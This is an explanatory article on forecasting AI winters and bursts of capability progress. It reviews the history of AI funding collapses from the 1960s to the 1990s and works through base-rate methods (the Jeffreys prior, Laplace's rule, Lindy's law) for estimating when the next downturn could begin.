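# Forecasting AI winters, bursts of progress and catastrophic interruptions

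## What counts as an AI winter or a burst of progress

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and interest in it fall sharply. A burst of progress is a period in which the capabilities of AI systems improve clearly faster than their earlier trend. Anyone who builds data centres, regulates AI or starts a doctorate in it makes an assumption, usually without quantifying it, about when the next winter or burst will come and how long it will last. Pandemics, wars and depressions make this harder to forecast, since any of them could delay progress for reasons unrelated to the technology.

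Enthusiasm for AI in the 1950s and 1960s gave way to funding cuts in the mid-1970s. A second boom, based on expert systems (programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules), collapsed at the end of the 1980s. Money and attention returned in the 2010s with deep learning, in which large networks of simulated neurons learn from data. Worldwide investment in AI reached a record in 2025.

### Where the term came from

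The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held its 1984 meeting in the middle of the second boom. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, opened a panel there by describing a deep unease among researchers who had been in the field for more than a few years. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) printed the discussion. In McDermott's worst case, within five years the US military's Strategic Computing Initiative would have failed to produce its self-driving vehicles. Japan would drop its Fifth Generation computer project, every start-up would fail, and the large companies would lose interest. Researchers would rename their projects because nobody would pay for anything connected with AI. McDermott said some people already called this the "AI Winter", a play on nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.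 McDermott thought both this outcome and a milder version were unlikely.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, described how such a collapse might start. Xerox, Schlumberger, Texas Instruments and other big companies were founding AI groups when the field had few trained people, so many recruits had done little more than read a book on the subject. In his scenario, those groups would disappoint, and the company presidents would complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, well above DARPA, the Pentagon agency that paid for much of the research. The science would then lose its funding. Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant", although a common retelling includes gloomy newspaper coverage as a step in the collapse.

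John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who shared the chair's surname, doubted the last link. In his view, a manager who expects a flawless program and gets a useful but imperfect one learns something about the technology and keeps paying for it. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shake-out among companies but steady or growing government funding. When an audience member recalled DARPA's retreat from speech research in the 1970s, Ohlander said there was no chance of a repeat.

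By the end of the decade, the worst case was happening much as Drew McDermott had sketched it, as the historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. Schank's starting point held up well, since Haigh traces the collapse of the expert-system market to companies that could not build the in-house skills to use the software. It should bother forecasters that McDermott, who listed the events in most detail, also thought them improbable. Apart from Ohlander's "nil", nobody on the panel gave a number, and only McDermott's list was specific enough to check later.

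### Money, interest and capability

People usually use "winter" to describe AI funding, scientific and public interest in AI, and AI capability as measured by tests, all at once. These often move together, but they have diverged several times.

The 1970s are the best-documented case. In an earlier column in Communications of the ACM, *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, Haigh argues that the winter usually dated from 1974 to 1980 hurt a handful of elite laboratories that depended on military funding, while the field around them grew. The AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership measures interest rather than budgets, so these figures rule out a general loss of interest among researchers but don't refute the funding cuts.

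Interest in artificial intelligence collapsed after the 1980s. References to it in English-language books fell by more than two thirds between their peak and 2010. But the downturn was uneven, according to Communications of the ACM: DARPA's speech recognition work progressed well while its other AI projects disappointed, and AI funding in South Korea rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

Corporate investment in AI fell by 44% between 2021 and 2023, even though during that period OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought AI more public attention than it had ever had.

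An invented example shows how this affects a forecast. At the start of 2027, a forecaster predicts that AI "will stall" by the end of 2029. Investors then lose confidence, and yearly investment falls from $600 billion to $250 billion. But the data centres that companies ordered before the fall still open on schedule, researchers keep finding better methods, and test scores rise as fast as before. Investment stalled but capability didn't, and because the prediction didn't specify which it meant, both the forecaster and anyone who disagreed can claim to have been right.

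Share prices and investor mood again need separate treatment. *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* (Stringham, 2026) cites a November 2026 Bank of America survey in which a record net 38% of fund managers thought companies were overinvesting in AI (the share who thought so minus the share who thought the opposite). In the same survey, 52% expected one or more of the biggest builders of AI data centres to announce spending cuts within six months. That month the Nasdaq, the US exchange where many technology companies list, lost its gains for the year. Yet Institutional Investor's *The AI Trade Has Lost Its Mania* found that the people who decide where large funds invest had not given up on AI. Most share trading moves existing shares between owners and gives the company no money. A fall in share prices affects investment mainly by making the next round of fundraising harder,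 which takes time to show in the yearly totals.

### A working definition of a winter

From here on, a winter means a period of one or more consecutive calendar years in which worldwide AI investment is at or below half of its highest earlier yearly total.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, has a suitable data series that adds up private funding rounds, mergers and takeovers, purchases of minority stakes, and public share offerings.

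| Year | Investment ($ billion) | Change on the year before | Against the highest earlier year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 360.7 | +63% | new peak |
| 2022 | 253.3 | −30% | −30% |
| 2023 | 201.0 | −21% | −44% |
| 2024 | 253.0 | +26% | −30% |
| 2025 | 581.7 | +130% | new peak |

The threshold for a winter in 2023 was $180.4 billion, half of the 2021 figure, and investment fell to about $21 billion above it. This near miss is a good argument for requiring a 50% fall. Under a 40% threshold, 2023 would have counted as a winter, though hardly anyone remembers it as one and the largest boom in the field's history was just beginning. The table also shows why the starting point matters. Investment never fell by more than 30% in a single year, so a forecaster who compares each year only with the one before could miss a slow winter.

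After 2025, the threshold for a winter is about $291 billion, which is more than the whole world invested in AI in 2024. The threshold will rise if a later year sets a new peak. A winter under this definition could therefore leave the field with more money than it had two years before the fall, which would feel very different from the winter of the 1970s.

The definition has other weaknesses. It does not count a plateau as a winter, so investment could stay at $580 billion for a decade, ruining companies whose plans assumed growth, without a winter ever starting. It also gives takeovers a lot of weight, although a takeover changes who owns a laboratory and need not change what it spends on research. Takeovers fell from $175 billion in 2021 to $82 billion in 2023, which accounted for more than half of the total decline. Private funding fell less, from $145 billion to $104 billion.

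The four categories leave out some of the largest sums. They exclude what a company like Google spends on data centres from its own funds, and Stanford HAI puts Google's total capital spending in 2025 at more than $150 billion. They also exclude the estimated $184 billion that Chinese government funds put into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Because the series starts in 2013, nobody can apply the definition directly to the earlier winters, so historians have to rely on agency budgets, company failures and membership lists for those periods.

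### A working definition of a burst

A burst is a period when AI capabilities grow clearly faster than their earlier trend. It is hard to judge whether growth has clearly sped up, because a lucky run of good results can look like a change of pace.

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, used prediction to test whether the pace had changed. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of a record of AI capabilities, from a single straight line to curves that bend steeply upward. It then checked how well each curve predicted the following months, added the next result and repeated the exercise. If a curve with a break or bend consistently predicts better than the straight line, the pace has probably changed.

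They ran this on four measures, and three showed a speed-up: a general index of test results, an index of mathematics tests, and the time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes 50% of the time. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The reasoning line started with a jump and then rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no change of pace, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

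Epoch AI estimates that scores on its general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that month. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 twenty-one months later, in June 2026. At the old pace, the best score would have been about 147. This is a large burst by the definition above.

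The burst's starting date is less certain. An earlier analysis of the same index, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put the break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, and estimated a 90% acceleration. So a question such as "will a burst begin before July 2024?" could have resolved either way, depending on which method its resolution criteria used.

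The gains that Epoch AI measured are also concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models on the results. Progress in writing, management or laboratory work may not have sped up. A rise from 130 to 140 on the index is not necessarily the same improvement as a rise from 150 to 160. A burst that lasts long enough also becomes the trend, so if the index climbs by 14 points every year until 2030, no new burst will have occurred, no matter how much the systems have changed.

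### What progress is made of

Forecasts of AI winters and bursts of progress depend on a few inputs: compute, algorithms, data, researchers and money. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train, test or run AI systems, and it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Developers need it for the large training runs that produce new models and, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* points out, for the experiments that lead to further progress. Algorithms are the methods, and "algorithmic progress" means improving them so that a developer can reach the same result with less compute. Data is the text, images, recordings and worked problems from which the systems learn. Researchers develop the methods and decide which experiments to run. Money pays for the other inputs, although training researchers and building power stations still take time.

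A change in one input can be mistaken for a change in all of them. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd warned that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain a strong result on long tasks in 2026. A developer that triples its compute once gets a single jump in performance, and would have to keep tripling it to sustain the new pace. Todd also judged that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up the field a great deal. This productivity gain matters more for forecasting than its present size suggests, because it makes AI an input to the research that produces it.

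### What a forecast looks like

"There will be another AI winter" is close to worthless as a forecast. It has no date, so nothing can ever prove it wrong. A usable forecast spreads probability over dates and durations. It might give a 10% chance that a winter starts by the end of 2028, 25% by the end of 2031 and 40% by the end of 2036, with the remaining 60% on later or never. It would add that a winter, if one comes, has an even chance of lasting more than four years. (These numbers are only there to show the form.)

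Forecasters usually start with the base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past periods. Something that happened once in fifty comparable years has a base rate of 2% a year. They then need a hazard rate, which is the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The hazard rate is a judgement about the future, and it can be higher or lower than the base rate if conditions have changed.

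Suppose the hazard is 2% every year. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 0.98, and the chance of getting through ten is 0.98^10, or about 0.817. The event therefore has about an 18% chance of happening during the decade. Adding 2% ten times gives 20%, which is slightly too high because it counts a decade more than once if the event would have happened more than once. The error grows over longer periods. Over fifty years, adding gives 100%, but the correct figure is 64%.

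The hazard can change over time. If it is 1% a year for five years and 3% a year for the next five, the ten-year total is again about 18%, but the chance for the first five years drops from just under 10% to just under 5%. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the ten-year probability but give quite different advice to someone who must decide this year.

The base rate of AI winters is disputed because it depends on which periods count as winters. If Haigh is right that the 1970s were not a winter, there has been one since the 1950s instead of two, which halves the base rate.

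## The record of past winters and recoveries

Forecasters have perhaps half a dozen episodes from which to estimate a base rate for AI winters, and the data on most of them are poor. Historians also disagree about how deep the funding cuts were and how long they lasted.

### The first boom and its deadlines

The Rockefeller Foundation paid $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. Much larger sums followed after 1962, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later renamed DARPA) opened an office for computing research. One MIT project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing. ARPA funded a few well-connected groups without competitive review. Haigh notes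 in *Communications of the ACM* that it reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined.

The researchers had real results. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Logic Theorist proved 38 of the 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a standard work on the foundations of mathematics (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, *A Brief History of AI*, 2022). Simon extrapolated boldly from such programs, and in 1960 he expected computers to match the brain's problem-solving abilities within a decade. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI group, wrote in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) that most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation.

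Simon's predictions for 1970 and 1985 were both wrong. But 1985 fell in the middle of AI's biggest boom up to that time, so a famous prediction can fail without causing a winter. Minsky's forecast is harder to score because a "generation" has no definite end.

The early programs did not scale because they searched through possible sequences of steps. With ten choices at each step, a five-step problem has 100,000 possible sequences and a twenty-step problem has 10^20. Many researchers assumed that faster computers would make longer problems solvable. In the 1970s, complexity theory (the mathematics of how much computing a problem needs) showed that many of AI's central problems were NP-complete or harder. Nobody had a method for solving such problems that avoided this exponential growth in the worst case.

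### Machine translation loses its sponsors

In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating a few dozen hand-picked Russian sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words. US agencies then paid for a decade of work on machine translation. By 1964 they were worried enough to set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which reported in November 1966.

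The committee found no system that could translate general scientific text without human correction. Georgetown's corrected output of 1962 had taken slightly longer than ordinary translation and cost more. Documents that went through the Air Force's system took 109 days, while outside contractors took a minimum of 65. The committee also found no shortage of human translators, since one government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month.

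In the chapter *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, the committee put government spending at some $20 million over ten years, which was more than the government paid for translation in a year. Historians still repeat that figure. In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) went through the committee's appendix and found that the total included conferences, the committee's expenses, a linguistics project in Pennsylvania and probably a good deal of computer equipment. Hutchins estimates that US agencies spent nearer $12–13 million on machine translation research in the United States.

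Substantial US government funding for machine translation stopped for about twenty years. When the halt began is less clear than the report's fame suggests, because the projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown had received no money after 1963. Work at the University of Texas continued until 1975 and resumed in 1978 with money from Siemens. Hutchins thinks the committee was right about the quality of the translations, but he faults it for comparing general-purpose systems, some still experimental, with the sentences rehearsed for the 1954 demonstration, and for considering only US agencies' need to read Russian.

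### Three cuts in the 1970s

The usual story of a 1970s winter combines events with different causes. One of these events concerned neural networks. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of the late 1950s had a single layer of adjustable weights between its inputs and outputs, and Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in *Perceptrons* (1969) that there are severe limits on what such a machine can compute. Their best-known example is "exclusive or", a function that is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. A unit in the machine switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold *t*. To compute "exclusive or", it must stay off when both inputs are off, so *t* must be at least zero. It must also switch on for either input alone, so each weight must exceed *t*. The two weights together then exceed 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

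Extra layers remove this limit, but nobody in 1969 had a good way to train them. Neural networks disappeared from the main AI textbooks. They returned after 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in *Nature* how to use backpropagation to adjust the weights in several layers at once. Neural networks had gone through a long winter while the AI field as a whole was growing.

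The most common marker for the start of the 1970s winter is the 1973 report that Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, wrote for Britain's Science Research Council. Haigh explains in Communications of the ACM that the council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important in the country. At least for Edinburgh, the report was therefore partly a result of the plan to cut funding, rather than an independent scientific verdict that caused the cut. Lighthill approved of industrial automation and of computer models of the brain, but he opposed the ambitious work meant to join the two into a science of machine intelligence. Research continued at a few universities, and large-scale government funding returned in 1983.

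In the United States, the pressure came from Congress. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969, passed amid anger over Vietnam and the military's hold on universities, limited the Defense Department to research with a direct military use. Haigh dates the explicit restriction on ARPA to 1973. Sources disagree about how this affected AI budgets. Technology's Stories says that ARPA became less optimistic and cut AI funding around 1970, after thinking machines failed to appear. According to the National Research Council, funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "even diminish much", although managers now demanded interim reports and tangible results. Money did move out of robotics after the Lighthill report and a similar American review, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute. The Council's account is more specific, but it relies mainly on published histories and interviews, and neither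 account gives total AI funding for the decade.

The cut to speech recognition is the only American funding cut with a clear dollar figure. In 1971 ARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to programs that could understand continuous speech, and it planned to follow this with a second five-year project. The target was a 1,000-word vocabulary, with a small group of speakers and little background noise. HARPY, from Carnegie Mellon, came closest to the target and may have exceeded it. But the agency and the researchers had not settled the details of the test in advance, like forecasters who write a question without resolution criteria, so they argued over whether HARPY had passed. Some managers decided that the programme had failed, and DARPA dropped the second project, which would have cost about $15 million at the same yearly rate. When DARPA returned to speech in 1984, managers and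 researchers agreed on the tests beforehand.

Membership of the field's professional group nearly tripled over the same period. Haigh suggests that the winter is well remembered because the cuts hit famous laboratories, whose members later gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs.

### The expert-systems boom

AI found paying customers in the 1980s. The most famous success of the period was XCON, an expert system that began with 480 rules and turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into complete lists of parts. According to Communications of the ACM, DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Toosi and colleagues describe the $40 million as extra revenue over nearly four years, which is about a quarter as much per year. Ted Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts total investment in expert systems at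 around $1 billion in 1985.

Governments also began funding AI, largely out of fear of one another. Japan's Fifth Generation project aimed to build computers that could converse, translate, interpret pictures and reason. Toosi and colleagues put its ten-year budget at more than $1.3 billion, while others put it at about $850 million. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a pioneer of expert systems who co-founded three companies, campaigned for an American response. Britain launched the £350 million Alvey programme, and in 1983 DARPA announced its Strategic Computing Initiative, with $1 billion planned over ten years. DARPA promised a self-driving land vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy. About 60% of the Initiative's money went to industry.

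The National Research Council reprints US federal spending on AI research for these years, the best budget series for any of the early episodes.

| Year | All federal AI research ($ million) | Without Strategic Computing | DARPA basic research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 105.6 | 56.6 | 21.6 |
| 1985 | 157.1 | 94.1 | 34.1 |
| 1986 | 252 | 136 | 41 |
| 1987 | 257 | 165 | 44 |
| 1988 | 274 | 159 | 36 |

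Most accounts start the second winter in 1987, but federal spending peaked in 1988. By then, only narrower categories of spending had fallen, such as DARPA's basic research, which dropped 18% in a year. Total spending grew by 7%, so someone watching only the total would not have seen a winter.

### The collapse from 1987

The Lisp machine industry, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed first, over roughly a year starting in 1987. Lisp machines were expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the programming language of most AI research. Companies such as Symbolics and Texas Instruments sold them to laboratories and corporate AI groups. Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to many more customers and improved them faster, and these machines could soon run Lisp programs well enough at a far lower price.

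IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* attributes the crash of the expert-systems market to this dependence on special hardware. That can't be the full explanation, since cheap workstations made expert systems cheaper to run. Software firms released versions for ordinary machines, yet customers' doubts still grew. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh instead points to upkeep. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems and their rules. At an assumed $100,000 each, they would have cost $5.9 million a year, which is easily worthwhile for a company that saves $40 million but not for one that saves $2 million. Haigh contrasts expert systems with relational databases, which were also developed in university and industrial laboratories and sold by start-ups in the same period. Companies found these databases useful without hiring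 a team of rare specialists, and Oracle, which sold them, became one of the world's most successful businesses.

DARPA's leaders lost patience at about the same time. They abandoned the self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved computing research towards high-performance numerical work such as weather modelling. Jack Schwartz, who took over the agency's computing office that year, regarded expert systems as little more than clever programming. General budget cuts under President Reagan added to the pressure. Japan closed the Fifth Generation project in 1992, before it had reached its original goals.

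Nobody has a good figure for the size of the fall. DARPA's information sciences budget, which included basic AI research among other things, dropped 37%, from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. A 1997 review estimated the North American market for expert systems at roughly $250 million, about 70% of all commercial AI, which implies a total of some $360 million. That is nearly two thirds below the $1 billion of 1985, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the earlier one includes what companies spent on their own AI departments and the later one counts sales. A winter by the 50% standard probably did start in the late 1980s, but the evidence is too thin to prove it.

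### A slow recovery under other names

Conference attendance gives a better idea of how long the winter lasted. It peaked in 1986, fell to its lowest point around 1999 and had fully recovered by the early 2010s, according to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*. Meanwhile, the number of AI-related patents granted by the US patent office rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, although changes in the office's rules on patenting algorithms explain some of the increase.

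Much of the progress in these years came from statistical methods that learned from data, and researchers often avoided the AI label. IBM's speech group trained its models partly on 100 million words of legal documents that the company had transcribed for its defence against antitrust charges. Bell Laboratories taught neural networks to read handwritten digits, and by 1996 commercial machines were using them to read cheques. Dragon Systems, whose founders had worked on ARPA's speech programme at Carnegie Mellon, released dictation software for ordinary continuous speech in 1997, about twenty years after DARPA had declined to fund the next stage. A sponsor who judged the work in 1976 by what it could sell would have seen little value in it.

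Large-scale funding returned after 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The growth since then has few precedents in the field. Senator counted the papers at the main American AI conference with "large language model" or its abbreviation in the title and found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. The same conference had eight papers with "expert" or "expert system" in their titles when it began in 1980.

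### Sixteen drawings of the same history

Many published timelines of AI show its fortunes as a curve with peaks for summers and troughs for winters. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, gathered 16 of them from journal papers, blogs and presentations and put them on one scale, with each curve's highest point at +10 and its lowest at −10. Combined, the timelines show 1995–2010 as a winter.

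The second winter is usually dated 1987–1993, so the two periods do not overlap. This is probably because people use "winter" to mean different things. The usual dates cover the years when sponsors were withdrawing, while an illustrator draws the level of excitement, which stayed low for years afterwards. Attendance fits both periods, since it was falling in 1990 and still low in 2005.

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen object to calling 1995–2010 an AI winter because a large body of AI research, on the Semantic Web and software agents, boomed in the middle of it. The Semantic Web was a plan, set out in 2001, to add machine-readable meaning to web pages so that software agents (programs that act on a user's behalf) could arrange appointments or make purchases. A Google Scholar search for "software agents" finds 463 results for 1990–94, 6,320 for 1995–99 and 15,700 for 2000–04. None of the 16 timelines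 mentions either subject. One explanation, from Ora Lassila, who helped write the 2001 plan, is that AI had such a bad name that researchers avoided the term. Drew McDermott's 1984 worst-case scenario had included researchers renaming their work in this way. Because of the renaming, any count of the words "artificial intelligence" will make the winter look deeper than it was.

A serious weakness of the method is that it grades the height of lines people drew, and few people who draw such curves work from budgets. The scores also depend on where each line starts. Suppose two people draw the same winter as a fall from 100 to 40, but one starts the line at zero in 1956 and the other at 60 in 1980. If the scale runs evenly from −10 at a drawing's lowest point to +10 at its highest, the bottom of the winter scores −2 on the first drawing and −10 on the second, where it is the lowest point.

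The 16 timelines are also not independent. Toosi and colleagues adapted theirs from a drawing by Noguchi and colleagues that is also in the sample, and others may share sources too. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen acknowledge that Google Scholar, the source of the publication counts, includes duplicates and papers that mention a phrase only in passing. Thousands of papers on software agents show that researchers were busy, but not that funding had recovered. The survey is good evidence of how people remember the period but weak evidence of when funding fell or returned.

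### Why the winters came

Broken promises clearly contributed to the funding cuts, and participants tend to blame them. Hans Moravec, who worked on robots at Stanford in the 1970s, recalled that researchers felt unable to promise less in a new proposal than they had in the last one, so their claims kept growing. But AI researchers had overpromised almost continuously since the 1950s, so overpromising can't explain why the cuts came when they did. Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM that forecasts in computer graphics and databases were also too optimistic, and that engineers eventually met and surpassed them. AI was more vulnerable to cuts because it depended on a few sponsors, needed expensive computers and for decades had little to sell.

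Technical limits alone also don't explain the timing of the winter. Expert systems were brittle, meaning they gave unreliable answers at the edge of what their rules covered, and they could not learn. They had the same faults in 1982, when money was pouring in. The difference by the time of the winter was that customers had owned the systems for a few years.

Politics explains the dates better. Congress acted because of Vietnam, the British council wanted to close a troublesome laboratory, and DARPA changed direction soon after getting new managers. A forecaster in 1968 who understood the technology perfectly would still have failed to predict the Mansfield Amendment. Cheap workstations were easier to predict, because anyone could compare the prices and speeds of the two kinds of machine each year.

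James Hendler, another author of the Semantic Web plan, argued in *Avoiding Another AI Winter* (2008) that several conditions coincided in the 1980s to bring on a winter. Cuts to basic research in the 1970s had left few new ideas to develop a decade later, so when customers discovered how brittle expert systems were, and general-purpose computers undercut the special hardware, the laboratories had no improved version to offer. If Hendler is right, the cause of a winter can precede it by ten years, and a forecaster should watch what funders are neglecting during a boom. However, the leading American laboratories apparently kept most of their money in the 1970s, so his argument has to rest on the shift from open-ended to applied work, which is harder to measure.

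### Which of these causes hold today

Today's AI boom resembles that of the 1980s in some ways. Promises are again enormous, and Senator cites an MIT finding that 95% of companies' pilot projects with generative AI were failing. That figure is from 2025, which is old for this field, and a failed pilot costs a company much less than a department writing rules for expert systems did. Renewal rates after several years of use would allow a better comparison with the 1980s, but few customers can have used generative AI that long.

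The technical limits that made expert systems fail don't apply in the same form to current systems, which learn from data rather than from rules written by hand. Capability has lately been rising faster than before. There may be another limit, but recent test results show no sign that the field has reached it.

Hardware looks different as well. Companies built Lisp machines in small numbers and sold them mainly to research laboratories, while today's AI chips come from some of the world's richest companies and work alongside their customers' other computing equipment. A cheaper substitute could still ruin anyone who had borrowed to build the expensive version. But it would also make AI cheaper to use, just as Sun's workstations made Lisp programs cheaper to run, so investment could collapse while capability kept rising.

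Private investors have replaced DARPA as the main source of money, and no single official can now do what Schwartz did in 1987. The field is therefore less vulnerable to one agency's change of mind, but probably more vulnerable to a general loss of confidence, since investors watch one another. Governments could still cause a winter through regulation. Senator describes a scenario in which competing companies deploy systems without understanding the risks, a disaster follows, and heavy regulation dries up funding for both research and applications.

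Hendler's condition may be the most worrying, because it is easy to miss during a boom. Researchers have moved from universities to companies, and one family of methods dominates the conferences. If the delay is ten years, neglecting the alternatives in the mid-2020s would start to matter in the mid-2030s, and only if the dominant methods had stopped improving by then.

A boom can also end without a winter. Senator thinks the boom in expert systems ended in disillusionment, but expectations can instead fall slowly to a realistic level, or the technology can live up to them, as the internet eventually did after the hype of the late 1990s.

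### Two ways to date the winters

A 2021 version of the encyclopaedia article *AI winter* gives the usual dates, 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. Senator roughly agrees but extends the second winter to the mid-1990s. Toosi and colleagues date the start of the first winter to funding cuts in the late 1960s. Haigh counts no winter in the 1970s and describes a two-decade slump after the expert-systems boom.

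The table compares Haigh's dating with the usual one. Each length is the end year minus the start year, so 1974–1980 counts as six years. Haigh gives no exact years, so the entries for that dating are approximate. The table leaves out the downturns in machine translation after 1966 and neural networks after 1969 because each affected only one branch of the field, though both lasted longer than either of the usual winters.

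| Dating | Onset | End | Length | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, first winter | 1974 | 1980 | 6 years | Lighthill report; limits that Congress placed on military research |
| Usual, second winter | 1987 | 1993 | 6 years | Collapse of the Lisp machine market; DARPA's change of direction |
| Haigh, 1970s | none | none | none | Cuts at a few elite laboratories while the field grew |
| Haigh, only winter | late 1980s | about 2010 | about 20 years | Companies could not maintain expert systems; government projects disappointed |

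## Estimating when the next winter will come and how long it will last

Almost all the evidence about when the next AI winter will start comes from two disputed past winters. Forecasters can count how often winters begin, extrapolate from the age of the current boom, or look for a regular cycle. Whichever approach they take, they have to use "winter" in its loose historical sense for the years before 2013.

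### Counting how often winters begin

By the usual dates, AI winters began in 1974 and 1987. Two onsets in the 70 years from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 to 2026 give a base rate of 2.9% a year. If that were the true rate and it stayed constant, the chance of a new winter starting within five years would be about 13%.

Nobody knows the true rate, though. At 1% a year, the chance of getting exactly two onsets in 70 years is 12%, and at 6% a year it is 13%. Because the record fits both rates about equally well, averaging over all possible rates is better than picking one.

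The weight each rate gets in this average depends partly on the forecaster's prior, meaning what they assumed before looking at the record. The Jeffreys prior is a common choice for people who know very little. For a hazard rate λ, its density is proportional to 1/√λ, so it gives more weight to low rates. Its advantage is that forecasters get the same answer whether they work with a yearly rate or the average number of years between winters.

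After T years with S onsets, the weight on each rate is proportional to λ^(S−½) × e^(−λT). The chance of getting through t more years at rate λ is e^(−λt). Averaging that over the weights gives:

chance of no onset in the next t years = (T / (T + t))^(S + ½)

The prior has the same effect as half an extra winter. With T = 70, S = 2 and t = 5, the formula gives (70/75)^2.5, or 0.84, so the chance of an onset within five years is about 16%. This figure is very uncertain, since the middle 90% of the weight covers rates from 0.8% to 7.9% a year, which correspond to five-year chances of 4% and 33%.

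Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, derived a closely related formula to fix a problem with Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace's rule puts the chance of success on the next trial at (S+1)/(T+2) after S successes in T trials, but it gives inconsistent answers when time does not divide naturally into trials. In their example, a hypothetical region has had no earthquake for ten years. Treating the decade as one trial gives a 67% chance of another quiet decade, while treating it as ten yearly trials gives 52%. Sevilla and Erdil instead treat time as continuous. They recommend an exponent of S+1 if the observation period starts independently of the events, and S if it starts with the first one. The AI record starts with the founding of the field, so S+1 applies and the five-year chance is 19%. An exponent of S would give 13%.

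The choice of dates matters more than the choice of prior. A field in a winter cannot enter a new one, so there is a good case for leaving winter years out of T. The computer scientist Henry Kautz (2024) dates the winters to 1967–1977 and 1988–2011, which leaves only 35 years since 1956 in which a new one could have begun. The halt in machine translation after 1966 could also count as a third winter. The table uses the Jeffreys prior throughout.

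| How the forecaster counts | Onsets | Years counted | Chance of an onset within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haigh's single winter, all years | 1 | 70 | 10% |
| Haigh's single winter, winter years left out | 1 | 50 | 13% |
| Usual two winters, all years | 2 | 70 | 16% |
| Usual two winters, winter years left out | 2 | 58 | 19% |
| Usual two plus machine translation, all years | 3 | 70 | 21% |
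| Kautz's two winters, winter years left out | 2 | 35 | 28% |

Kautz counts the same number of winters as the usual account but gets nearly twice the probability of a winter, because his winters take up half the field's history. The end date of the later winter probably deserves as much debate as whether the 1970s "really" had one.

Under the 50% definition, investment could have fallen to half its earlier peak in any of the 12 years from 2014 to 2025, but it never did. The Jeffreys prior then gives a 16% chance of such a fall over the next five years, while Sevilla and Erdil's version gives 29%. With no events on record, these estimates depend mostly on the prior, so the match with the earlier 16% is a coincidence. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* warns that Laplace's original rule tends to overestimate the chance of unprecedented events because it gives the event a 50% chance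 on the first trial.

### Extrapolating from the age of the boom

Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that something of unknown cause will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gave an argument for this kind of estimate in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Suppose a boom has lasted T years and we are observing it at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The boom ends within t more years only if that share is greater than T/(T+t), and the chance of this is:

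1 − T/(T+t) = t/(T+t)

When t equals T, the chance is one half, which is Lindy's law.

Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) applies the rule to AI. His intuition is that a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago is very unlikely to erupt in the next hour, while one that erupted ten minutes ago probably will. Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so it has lasted seven years (T = 7). The rule then gives a 2/9, or 22%, chance that the trend ends within two years.

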